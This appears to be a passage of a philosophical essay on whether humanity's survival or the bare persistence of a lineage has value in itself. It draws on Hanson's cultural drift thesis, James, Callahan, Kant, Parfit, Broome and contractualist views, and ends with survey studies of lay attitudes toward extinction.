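The economist Robin Hanson applies evolutionary reasoning to cultures in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. People copy practices from one another, and practices that help a group grow tend to spread. Hanson thinks this process keeps cultures healthy only if there are many cultures, the failing ones shrink, and neither the cultures nor their circumstances change too fast.

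In 1700, Hanson says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with roughly a thousand people. Most lived close to starvation, so a culture that took up a harmful custom soon gave way to its neighbours. The world economy had been doubling about once every thousand years, and each generation tried to live as the last one had. Since then, states have merged the peasants into one or two hundred nations, and elites around the world now share a single culture. Wealth and peace allow failing cultures to survive. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and youth movements change customs for reasons that have little to do with what helps a culture last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as one symptom.

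Hanson expects the population, the economy and the rate of innovation to decline, and religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to take over. He thinks such groups could dominate in another couple of centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate there would be about 410 million in two hundred years, so they could dominate by then only if the number of other people fell enormously.

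The forecast also assumes that enough children stay in their communities. Ivan points out that in Israel people keep moving from stricter communities to laxer ones. Hanson answers that people who leave need a large and attractive society to join, and he expects that society to be gone. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online critique, suggests that liberal groups may split off from the Amish and become the majority. Hanson admits that he makes no strong, confident claims about many of the details.

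The cyberneticians Heylighen and Turchin drew advice from evolution that is nearly the opposite of Hanson's. Biologists contrast animals that breed fast and die young, such as mice, with animals that live long and have few offspring, such as elephants. Heylighen and Turchin thought that modern society increasingly resembled the conditions that suit elephants, and that people should therefore concentrate on long life and suppress the inherited tendency to have many children. Hanson thinks that having few children may end our culture. Someone who chose their values by predicting what evolution would favor would have to change them whenever the prediction changed.

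A correct forecast of which values will win would not be a reason to adopt them either. If a scholar learned that communities hostile to open inquiry would eventually replace all others, she would have a reason to hide books, train students or perhaps have more children, but no reason to value inquiry less. A dialogue in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* includes the confident prediction that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". This is very likely true in the long run, since people who are badly enough adapted leave no descendants, but it would be just as true if those descendants were cruel.

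### Whether Hanson needs survival as a final value

In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella interviews Hanson for a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The "must" could mean that any lasting successor will be adaptive, or that only an adaptive one would deserve to succeed us. The theory of drift supports the first claim but only partly supports the second. A successor that soon died out could not preserve much of what people value, but one that lasted might not preserve it either.

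According to the critique of Hanson's argument, whether drift is a problem depends on whose point of view one takes. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has stopped having children, selection is working as expected. Hanson's specific worries, such as the loss of liberality, all arise from inside the culture under threat. In what appears to be his own reply, Hanson agrees that the loss matters because we value things about our culture. He says that Romans who liked their culture should likewise have wanted to prevent its fall.

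Hanson told Ivan much the same. He values open intellectual inquiry most in our culture, and he advises people to pick the few things they care about most and "package" them with something adaptive that will help preserve them. He says he doesn't know what he can do for people who don't care what happens in a few centuries. If survival were the standard of value, he could tell them that they were making a moral mistake. He treats adaptiveness as a condition for keeping whatever people value, which is the humble role that Moore thought evolution could properly play.

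This makes a practical difference when survival would require great sacrifices. Hanson mentions orphanages that would raise children for profit and sell them at eighteen as one possible remedy for low birth rates. He favours a different remedy but thinks this one belongs on the list. Someone who wants a culture to last because it respects freedom has no reason to save it by selling children. If survival were the only thing of final value, the only objection would be that the scheme might not work.

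Hanson's preferred solution doesn't ask people to value survival for its own sake either. He wants a more competent form of government, guided by betting markets, to pursue a goal that people could treat as sacred, such as getting a million people living in space as soon as possible. A declining civilisation could not achieve this, so the government would have to prevent the decline, and survival would be a by-product. Akritidis thinks people have mistaken the means of survival for ends, but Hanson's plan would work better if people went on caring about ends other than survival.

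In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post on his blog, Hanson is a little more hopeful. If AI reaches roughly human level before our civilisation falls, he thinks capitalism might drive the evolution of AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. A reader asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In a separate comment, a reader complains that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things, including a culture's ability to spread, its tendency to give its members children, and an AI's ability to make a profit for its owner. By his own argument, Hanson needs to answer the question about cutting humans out, because an AI culture that spread without carrying on anything we value would not save what he fears losing.

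Hanson goes further in *You Are Not Your Values*, where he compares values to clothes, which people take off and replace when they find a big stain. But a stain is a defect only because the wearer cares how the clothes look. Similarly, someone can give up a value because it endangers other values they care about more. To be willing to give up any value in order to survive, they would have to care about survival for its own sake. Hanson may do so, since he told Ivan that his priority is to avoid extinction, so that "something goes on from us and continues". His theory of drift might help him achieve this, but it gives people who don't care what continues, or whether anything does, no reason to share his priority.

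## Whether the mere persistence of a lineage has value

Hanson's hope that something will go on from us does not specify what it would be like. A lineage is a chain of beings in which earlier members produce later ones, by birth or by manufacture. Its bare persistence is its continuation apart from anything good in its members' lives or actions. Critics of survival as a goal think that bare persistence has no value, and that anyone who wants a lineage to continue must therefore say what is good about it.

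In an 1879 review in the *Nation*, the American philosopher and psychologist William James objected that his contemporaries had made a god of "survival naked and abstract, with the denial of any substantive excellence in what survives". He was reviewing essays by W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician who had explained conscience by its usefulness to the tribe. James thought survival a very strange place to stop thinking. Clifford's readers can say that courage is good because it helps people survive, but if asked what survival is good for, they can only answer that it leads to more survival.

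A defender of the view that persistence is valuable in itself could reply that every explanation of value has to stop somewhere. A woman who plays the piano for pleasure can't say what the pleasure is for. But anyone who has felt pleasure has some idea why it is worth having. Learning that a lineage lasted another ten thousand years doesn't give us a similar idea of why its survival was worth having, since we would want to know what those years were like before deciding whether to be glad.

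In an essay on Spencer the year before, James had suggested that people could not tolerate the thought of merely existing without at least some play, art, philosophy, religious feeling or wit. In another review of 1879, he considered the idea that "right" means whatever succeeds. He pointed out that nobody yet knows what will succeed, so people are free in the meantime to back their own preferences and try to make them win. A tyrant could take this advice as easily as a reformer. *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, an essay on a lecture by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, similarly charges that a consistent evolutionist has no standard of value except mere existence.

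James thought survival mattered. According to Levinson, in *William James's Love of Life in the Consciousness of Impotence*, he hoped for "the survival of the humanly fittest", meaning the survival of what is loving and lovable in human life. James answers his own question to Clifford with the word "humanly", which also implies that survivors without these qualities would disappoint him.

In *Survival as a Human Value*, the Lutheran theologian Hefner (1980) suggests why people overlook such a simple objection. He noticed that once survival comes up in discussion, it tends to crowd out every other value, especially when scientists are taking part. He borrows an idea from the ethicist Arthur Dyck, who thought we feel that something ought to exist when we see a gap it would fill, as when a melody breaks off before its last note. Extinction looks like the largest possible gap, so people feel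 they must deal with it before anything else.

Hefner also reports that the scientists usually argue that if people neglect some basic need, humanity will die out, or at least live badly. These are separate claims. Sailors who get no vitamin C eventually die, but sailors who get no company may live for years and be wretched. Someone who counts both as threats to survival has already assumed that survivors should live well, and makes that different value seem more urgent by treating it as part of survival.

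### Descendants with nothing good in their lives

Moore recommended testing whether a thing has value for its own sake by imagining it existing alone and asking whether it would still be good. Descent can't exist without descendants, so to apply the test we can imagine descendants whose lives have nothing to recommend them except their descent.

Suppose that humanity lasts another million years and that everyone born after the first century is in constant pain. They have children because an instinct compels them to, and nothing they do will ever improve their condition. If it could improve, we might want them to hold on until it did, and so value their survival for what it could lead to. Since it cannot, it is very hard to believe that anyone should try to bring this future about. Most people would prefer that humanity end quietly with a childless generation.

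This case shows that persistence isn't enough to make a future worth having. It doesn't show that persistence is worthless, because persistence might have some value that the pain, itself a great evil, outweighs.

A better case would remove what is good without adding anything bad. Suppose our descendants gradually evolve to lose all conscious experience. They still eat, breed and repair their houses, but they feel nothing. After half a million years, a disease kills them all. If mere persistence had value, their long survival would have been worth something, and it would have been better still if the disease had come later. But it is hard to see for whom, or in what way, that would have been better.

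Some people will disagree, and may ask why a species of sleepwalkers should matter less than a species of orchid, whose loss we regret although orchids feel nothing. But people who regret the loss of an orchid usually mention its beauty, its rarity, or the moth that depended on it. If they are right, the orchid was valuable for something besides its persistence. The sleepwalkers might be too, since they might build handsome houses. To judge persistence alone, we would have to imagine that the sleepwalkers were common and their houses ugly, and few people are likely to regret the loss of such a species.

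A defender might say instead that the sleepwalkers are no longer human, so humanity did not survive. That may be right, but the lineage did survive, because the sleepwalkers descend from us by an unbroken chain of births. If they don't count because they lack consciousness, then the defender wanted to preserve consciousness rather than the lineage itself. Johann Frick, a philosopher, holds that humanity has final value. If he values something about human beings that the sleepwalkers have lost, then he too wants to preserve that feature rather than the lineage itself.

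Hefner uses the example of walruses mating on a beach. On one evolutionary account, the males try to place their sperm in as many females as they can, and the females choose the males who offer their young the best prospects. Hefner grants that this explains a good deal of animal behaviour, but objects that it leaves out most of what people are after when they try to survive. A human population that had kept only this mating behaviour would be a successful lineage, but he thinks we would not regard its success as ours.

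### An equally good civilisation with no link to us

We can also imagine a future that is just as good but whose inhabitants are not descended from us. Suppose that a distant planet has simple animals that would evolve into intelligent beings if left alone. If humanity survives, it will settle the planet first, and the intelligent beings will never evolve. If humanity dies out because people choose not to have children, those beings will evolve and build a civilisation without ever learning that we existed. They will be as numerous and happy as the human settlers would have been, and as good at music and mathematics.

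It is difficult to say why the human future would be better from an impartial point of view, since both futures contain everything that people usually praise in a civilisation. A person who judges them equally good can still think that humanity has great value, but must admit that something else could have replaced it. Hefner notes that the survival of one species may depend on another dying out or never arising, and asks on what grounds people could prefer their own. The same question applies here, and if people answer "because it is our lineage", the natives could say the same of theirs.

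Many people would still prefer the human future, and the most natural defence of this compares humanity to a family. A farmer whose grandparents cleared the land wants her children to have it after her. She knows the family across the valley would farm it just as well and be just as happy there, but this doesn't change her mind. We wouldn't think her confused or wicked, unless she cheated the neighbours to get her way. If she may care about her own line without claiming it is better than others, perhaps humanity may do the same.

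This answer seems reasonable, but it supports only a partial reason. The farmer doesn't expect the neighbours to share her preference, and a judge deciding who owned the land would have to ignore it. The defender can reply that humanity is different because every human belongs to the family, so there are no neighbours to consult. A partial reason that everyone shared would be nearly as useful as an impartial one. But people can belong to a family without caring whether it continues. A farmer's brother may be fond of all his relatives and still be content to be the last of them, and the people of the childless generation are like him.

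The comparison also fails to show that bare persistence has value. If the farmer learned that her descendants would live in agony on the farm for a thousand years, the fact that they were hers would distress her more rather than console her. She wants her family in particular to do well, but she doesn't want it to continue no matter what.

Descent may not be the part of the relationship she cares about. Suppose that humanity sends frozen embryos to the distant planet, and machines there raise the children in a culture the machines invented. The children inherit only our genes and never find out where they came from. Anyone who prefers them to the natives must do so because of their genes alone. People do sometimes feel a tie to relatives they have never met, as some adopted children do when they search for their birth parents. But they want to meet these relatives or learn about them. They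 don't usually think that the existence of a relative they don't know about makes the world better.

The defender still has a good reply, which is that descent may add value only in combination with other things. Moore himself warned that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so something worthless alone may still add value to a whole. An empty frame may be worth nothing to look at and yet improve a picture. Similarly, descent might add nothing to the lives of miserable or unconscious descendants, but make good lives matter more to us, or even matter more impartially, when they continue our own history. The sleepwalkers and the embryos don't refute this view, because it doesn't claim that descent has value on its own. The natives on the distant planet are evidence against the impartial version, but only for people who judge the two futures equally good.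 But anyone who defends lineage this way has accepted James's point, because they now have to explain what kind of lives descent is supposed to improve.

### Lasting longer or being surer to last

Anyone who wants humanity to survive also has to say for how long, and how to compare a shorter but safer future with a longer but riskier one. Suppose we must choose between option A, which gives humanity a 99% chance of lasting exactly 1,000 years, and option B, which gives it a 50% chance of lasting exactly 1,000,000 years. Under either option, humanity otherwise dies out at once.

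| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting the first 1,000 years | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of lasting any longer than that | 0% | 50% |
| Expected duration | 990 years | 500,000 years |

The expected duration is the length of the future multiplied by the chance of getting it. By this measure, B is about 500 times better than A. But anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive the next thousand years should choose A, since B is fifty times as likely to end in immediate extinction. Someone who maximizes expected duration and someone who prioritizes the next thousand years both want humanity to survive, and we can't determine which of them understands survival correctly from the concept alone.

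We could stipulate that the goal is to maximise humanity's expected duration. But then we would have to prefer a plan with a 0.1% chance of a million years and a 99.9% chance of immediate extinction to a plan with an expected duration of 990 years, because the first plan's expected duration is 1,000 years. We could instead stipulate that the goal is to maximise the chance of lasting to a particular date. But if two plans were equally likely to reach that date, we would have no reason to prefer one that took humanity far beyond it to one that let humanity die out the next morning. We would also have to justify the choice of date.

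Akritidis's goal of surviving forever does no better. Neither option gives humanity any chance of achieving it, so they are equally bad by that standard. If Handfield is right that the universe will support life for only a finite time, then every option we will ever have is equally bad by that standard.

Hefner noticed a simpler form of this problem. He had heard estimates that a species lasts twenty to forty million years on average. If every species ends, the goal can only be to live and reproduce successfully for a certain period, and he asked whether that period should be the full twenty million years or less. He also found little agreement about what is supposed to survive. Different scientists had told him that it was the individual, the species, the gene or the culture, and one of them, Ralph Burhoe, had spoken of evolution itself, as Heylighen and his colleagues later did.

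This objection has limits, because uncertainty makes other goals hard to pursue too. People who want to maximise happiness also disagree about whether to take a safe small gain or gamble on a large one, but they have more to base the choice on. A patient choosing between a treatment that will almost certainly give her two years and one that might give her twenty can think about what she would do with the time. She has a reason to choose the safe treatment if she wants to see her daughter married in the spring, but may have a reason to gamble if she hopes to bring up a newborn son. Someone who wants humanity to finish a particular piece of science, or to give as many people as possible a good life, can think about A and B in the same way. Someone who values only persistence can't, because on their view the years have no particular purpose.

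### What a single goal would cost

Even a precisely defined goal of survival would cause problems if it were the only moral goal. The slightest reduction in the risk of extinction would then justify any loss of wellbeing.

Suppose that ten billion people live at a wellbeing of 8, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A world government is considering a century of rationing, curfews and constant drills, which would reduce everyone's wellbeing to 1. The programme would cut the chance that humanity dies out in that century by one in a hundred million, from 1% to 0.999999%. If humanity would last a further million years after surviving the century, the programme would add a hundredth of a year, or less than four days, to humanity's expected survival.

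People who care about wellbeing would reject the programme. If the population stays the same size, losing 7 points for a hundred years is a total loss of 700, while gaining 8 points for a hundredth of a year is a total gain of 0.08. The loss is nearly nine thousand times as large. If survival is the only goal, the loss doesn't count and the government should go ahead, even if the programme reduced everyone's wellbeing to −5 or had to last forever.

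A defender might doubt that such a programme would work, since miserable people often rebel, neglect their children and start wars. These effects give a government that cares only about survival some reason to keep people content. But the figure of one in a hundred million already includes them, and it would be surprising if making people happy were always the safest policy. The defender could also let wellbeing break ties between equally safe policies, but two policies almost never have exactly the same effect on extinction, so wellbeing would almost never count.

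People with other goals can reach harsh conclusions too. Someone who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live would accept the programme if humanity were going to last about nine billion years at its present size, or a shorter time with a larger population. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives great weight to future people. But such a person makes the sacrifice for the sake of good lives and would refuse if the later lives were going to be bad, while someone whose only goal was survival would have no reason to consider how good those lives would be.

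Daniel Callahan, an American philosopher who helped found bioethics, gave this danger its best-known name in his book *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973). Kirkus Reviews described one of the book's main themes as the opposition between a collective urge to survive and the rights of individuals. The review's medical examples include whether society may forbid people to have children with costly disabilities, and which kidney patients should get dialysis when there isn't enough for everyone. Callahan also pointed out that governments had appealed to survival to justify the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and apartheid in South Africa.

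We could object that the threat in these political cases was imaginary or exaggerated, and that nobody's survival required such measures. Callahan agreed that leaders often invoke survival dishonestly, but he thought the danger remained when the threat was real, because people who rightly fear for their survival may still destroy everything that made them worth saving. He concluded that if survival requires human degradation, there is no moral reason to try to ensure it. He accepted that survival is a precondition of every human achievement, but he denied that this makes it more important than those achievements.

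Immanuel Kant made the still stronger claim in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that if justice perishes, there is no longer any value in human beings' living on the earth. He was discussing punishment, and rejecting the maxim that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish. He then imagines doctors who offer to spare a condemned criminal if he submits to dangerous experiments. The doctors would learn something useful to everyone, but Kant says a court should refuse them with contempt, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice.

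Few people now share Kant's view that a court must insist on the execution. His remark also seems too strong if taken literally. People who live under very unjust governments still fall in love and enjoy their dinners, and it would be strange to tell them that their lives have no value. But we can accept a more modest version, that surviving in a sufficiently unjust way may not be worthwhile. Even this version does more than limit what people may do to survive. Someone who obeys such a limit may still think that the survival it forbids would be extremely valuable, and wish that they were free to pursue it. Kant's thought is that if people gave up justice in order to go on living, their survival would be worthless.

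### Whether constraints rescue the goal

A defender of survival may object that nobody proposed pursuing it by any means. We could add constraints, such as bans on killing, enslaving and experimenting on people without their consent. Survival would then be the only positive goal, and people would have to pursue it within these limits. This view is consistent, and it deals with much of what worried Callahan. The world government could not impose its century of drill by force, and no one could make the last generation have children.

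Constraints can also deal with the descendants in permanent pain, if we include a ban on creating people whose lives would be torment. They don't help with the sleepwalkers, because an unconscious being can't suffer or be disappointed, so nobody wrongs it by creating it. If people had to choose between a conscious posterity lasting 900,000 years and an unconscious one lasting a million, and neither choice would harm anyone, the goal of survival would favour the sleepwalkers.

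Constraints also do not require people to help anyone. Suppose a town has honestly raised some money and can spend it on painkillers for the dying or on a telescope that would very slightly improve the chance of spotting a dangerous asteroid. Neither purchase would involve killing, robbing or deceiving anyone. If survival is the only positive goal, the town should buy the telescope. It would have a reason to buy painkillers only once it could buy nothing else that made extinction even slightly less likely.

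We could add a rule that people must relieve serious pain when they can. But the goal of such a rule, like that of the nurse's duty to her dying patient, is someone's comfort, so survival would no longer be the only goal. If the dignity that McNerney adds to survival is only a constraint, the town may still neglect its dying residents.

It also matters why the constraints hold. If they hold only because societies that respect them last longer, they will give way whenever breaking them would be safer, and they protect no one from the world government. If they hold because people matter in their own right, then something besides persistence has value. A follower of Kant would say, correctly, that we can respect people without trying to increase their number, so no second goal follows. But the defender now believes that human beings have a worth that makes it wrong to sacrifice them, and would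 surely mention it if James asked what was so excellent about the survivors. The natives of the distant planet have this worth too, but it isn't obvious that the sleepwalkers do.

Hefner instead includes the missing values in the meaning of "survival". He worries that if survival is the supreme value, everything else counts only as a successful or failed strategy for surviving, and that religion and much of the rest of human life would then look pointless. On the religious view he describes, human beings have not genuinely survived unless love, justice, self-giving and awe are present among them.

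Survival in Hefner's sense is a much more attractive goal, but its appeal comes from the love and justice it requires. A population that lasted twenty million years without either would have survived only in the ordinary sense. He also allows that God may let the human species end, provided that its worth to God and to the rest of creation isn't obliterated. So the continued existence of *Homo sapiens* is not enough for survival as he understands it, and apparently isn't necessary either.

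## The lives of present and future people as reasons for survival

If survival needs something good to make it worthwhile, one obvious candidate is that more people would live good lives. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls this the Argument from Additional Lives and finds early versions of it in the work of Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit. In outline, it runs as follows:

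1. Other things being equal, an additional good life makes the world better.
2. If humanity goes extinct soon, this will prevent a very large number of good lives.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, it would be very bad if humanity went extinct soon.

Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, gave the argument its best-known illustration in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would agree that peace is best and the death of everyone worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. He expected most people to think the opposite, since the first war already kills nearly everyone. Henry Sidgwick would have agreed with Parfit, since he condemned universal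 childlessness because he thought people should produce as much happiness as possible.

In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people would never live if humanity died out. He assumed humanity would otherwise last 10 million years, with a stable population and lives of about 100 years. The population would be replaced 100,000 times in that period. With 5 billion people, slightly more than were alive when he wrote, that makes 500 trillion. On these figures, the first war in Parfit's example would kill 4.95 billion people, and the second would kill 50 million more and prevent 500 trillion from ever living.

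Nobody knows whether humanity would last that long, but the argument doesn't depend on certainty. If the chance were only one in a thousand, the expected number of later people would still be 500 billion. Someone who thought an absent life mattered a hundredth as much as a death would then regard their absence as equivalent to 5 billion deaths.

It is less clear that future people's lives would be good. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether the good in all future history would outweigh the bad. He said our descendants might make the future very good, but as Mogensen remarks, that is a much weaker claim than saying they will. Humanity's survival also affects other animals, whose lives matter too. The philosopher Todd May argued in 2018 that people inflict so much torment on animals, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human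 extinction would be desirable. Frick's version of the argument sets such effects aside with the words "all else equal", but a judgment about whether humanity should actually survive has to include them.

The argument also supports survival only as a means to additional good lives. Sagan's 500 trillion people could live within one million years if the population were ten times larger. Handfield compares a population the size of New York's that lasts a short time with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. If both contain the same number of equally good lives, he sees no reason to prefer the longer history. The argument also doesn't require the additional lives to be human, so artificial minds would count if they could live well. Survival can still be an extremely important goal on this view, because it is hard to see how so many people could live without it.

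### Making people happy and making happy people

Many people reject the first premise. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes this remark and calls the thought behind it the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it is our most common intuition on the subject and shares it himself, but concludes that it is false.

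The intuition that adding people to the world is ethically neutral deeply affects ordinary judgments, as Broome shows with the example of road safety. If a government makes the roads safer, some young people who would have died will live to have children, and many of those children will have children too. The descendants will soon outnumber the people saved. Yet economists who calculate the benefits of safer roads count only the lives extended, and Broome knew of none who had included the descendants' wellbeing.

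Broome thinks people leave it out because they don't regard a new person's wellbeing as a reason to create that person. He finds this a better explanation than the concern that the world already has enough people and each new one uses up resources. A motorist whose life is saved will also use resources for years, and nobody counts that as a reason to let her die. People make exceptions for wretched lives, which they think it is bad to create, and perhaps for extraordinarily good ones. They treat the lives in between as a neutral range, in which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

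If this is right, it is no loss if the 500 trillion people in Sagan's estimate never exist, and Parfit's second war is worse than the first only because it kills another 50 million people. Nobody would have a reason to keep humanity going for the sake of people who might otherwise never exist.

### Broome's objection that neutrality is greedy

To illustrate Broome's objection, suppose that Tom exists whatever happens, Ann may or may not be born, and the neutral range runs from 1 to 10.

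| World | Tom's wellbeing | Ann's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Never exists |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

"Neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, A would be as good as B, and also as good as a world in which Tom had 8 and Ann had 6. B would then be as good as the world in which Ann has 6, but that world is clearly better, since it is better for Ann and no worse for Tom.

A defender of neutrality can say instead that A and B are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice was better, but a small advantage to one would not necessarily have settled the matter.

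C seems better than B, because its total is higher and its worse-off person has 6 rather than 2. If Ann's existence is neutral, A isn't better than B. So A isn't better than C either, because anything better than C would also be better than B. But C differs from A only in that Tom loses 2, which is bad, and Ann exists, which is supposed to be neutral. We would expect C to be worse than A, but Ann's existence has cancelled Tom's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it cancels good and bad things that it should not affect.

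The same numbers make it hard for a defender of neutrality to say that a massacre of all humanity would make the world worse. In world E, Tom dies early, with a lifetime wellbeing of 6, and Ann is never born. Adding Ann to E at 6 would produce C, so if her existence is neutral, C isn't better than E. But C is better than B, so B, in which Tom lives out his life and Ann is born, can't be better than E. If we replace Tom with everyone now alive and Ann with everyone who might follow, killing everyone might not make the world worse. Whether it does depends on how much the living would lose, how well later people would live, and how wide the neutral range is. Broome argues that neutrality leads to a similar conclusion about global warming, and he finds that conclusion absurd. Global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change the number of people who ever live, so on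 this view it is probably neutral.

He concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of wellbeing. Creating a person makes the world better if their wellbeing would be above that level, and worse if it would be below. This doesn't show that extinction would be bad, because we don't know where the level is. Suppose the 500 trillion future people would each have a wellbeing of 5. If the neutral level is 3, each of them adds 2 to the value of the world. If it is 6, each of them subtracts 1, even though their lives may be good for them. Frick points out that Broome doesn't endorse the additional-lives argument for this reason. In later work, Broome said that extinction would most plausibly be very bad, but that philosophers had much to do before they could be sure.

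Defenders of neutrality have several replies. Under the restricted neutrality that Roberts defends, adding Ann at 2 isn't neutral, because she could have had 6, so the argument from A to C fails at its first step. But future people could almost always be better off than they will be, so Roberts's rule may offer little guidance about most real futures. Frick argues that neutrality doesn't have to satisfy Broome's demand that neutral things never cancel good or bad ones. On his view, wellbeing matters only if someone exists to have it. So we have a reason to prefer Ann at 6 to Ann at 2, but none to prefer Ann at 6 to no Ann. Someone who takes this view can still say that killing everyone is wrong, but may not always be able to say that it is wrong because it makes the world worse.

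It is hard to find a theory in this area without an awkward consequence. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* surveys views that use one or more neutral levels and argues that each view implies at least one implausible discontinuity.

We could also try to give people in the distant future less weight by discounting their wellbeing. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about 21,000 times less than one today. Broome objects that the same rate would have to apply to the past, so killing thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars would be much worse than killing millions in the Second World War. People who discount only from the present onwards avoid this result, but then the value of an event depends on when someone judges it.

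### What people owe to one another

Broome allows that the intuition may be partly correct, if it is about what people must do rather than what is good. A couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by not having one. Perhaps humanity likewise has no responsibility to produce future generations. The childless generation would then have failed in no duty, even though it left the world worse than it could have been.

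In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) defends a similar conclusion using contractualism, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning that they concern its effects on someone's wellbeing, rights or treatment. A reduction in total happiness is not sufficient grounds.

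Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various kinds of psychological trauma.

She accepts only the third and fourth, because contractualism requires a person who is affected. But she allows impersonal values to matter indirectly. For example, someone who cares deeply about animals could object to a principle that permitted cruelty to them if it prevented her from living by her values. A historian might object to the end of civilisation because it would ruin her life's work. But her objection would concern what happened to her, and it would disappear if nobody felt as she did.

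On this view, a government that could deflect an asteroid but didn't would wrong everyone the asteroid killed, while the childless generation would wrong no one. A few of its members might dread being among the last people, but others would have a much stronger objection to a rule that made them have children to relieve that dread.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with the reasons that Finneron-Burns and Frick give for preventing extinction, but deny that contractualism itself rules out giving weight to people who might never exist. They argue that Finneron-Burns and Frick would need a further argument to exclude such people.

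One such argument is that possible people never have anything to complain about. If a principle permits extinction and humanity dies out, they never exist and so aren't deprived of anything, and if a principle forbids extinction and they are born, they got what they needed. Someone who wants to include them could reply that a person can be glad to exist, and that this counts in favour of the principle that led to their existence even if nobody would otherwise have had a complaint. The disagreement is then about whether we owe it to people only to avoid giving them justified complaints, or must also consider what they could be grateful for. If only complaints count, Finneron-Burns's conclusion seems right. In that case survival isn't a goal in its own right, but people have duties to prevent the deaths and traumas that extinction would involve.

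### What people say when asked

Psychologists have tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then gave 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's comparison with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately killed 80% of the world's population, and one that killed everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

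Each participant saw one of five versions. The control version described only the outcomes. In another, zebras replaced humans, and in a third, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the "salience" version, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the "utopia" version, they were told that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

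The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table shows the percentage of those who ranked the outcomes as expected who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
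|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. The change from 99% to 80% makes the result more striking. The larger catastrophe killed an additional 20% of humanity instead of 1%, yet fewer than a quarter of the British control group thought this difference was the greater one. The increase in the sterilisation version was significant in Britain but not quite in the United States (*P* = 0.059), and even in this version most people in both countries did not find extinction uniquely bad. This version most resembles the case of the childless generation, although its last generation has no choice.

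Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims of a catastrophe and neglect its long-term consequences. In the salience version, a short reminder of those consequences doubled the British figure, which supports this explanation. But the reminder did not persuade about half of those who read it, and some of them may have thought that people who never come to exist don't matter. When participants in the first survey were asked whether the world becomes better if a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

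The utopia version is harder to interpret because it told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the other versions did not mention. Some participants may have been more troubled by that loss than by the absence of happy people. The researchers also found that participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that deliberation may lead people towards Parfit's view. That would be some evidence for his view, but people who are good at avoiding trick answers to puzzles can still be wrong about ethics.

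The original team conducted the American and Oxford replications. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, did not repeat the comparison between the two catastrophes, but they confirmed the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, while 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons their American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

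Participants didn't treat survival as the only goal. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it by itself, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American in the first sample thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century and would need a 30% chance to deserve the highest priority. If survival were the only thing worth pursuing, a much smaller chance would be enough.

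### When the same considerations favour an end

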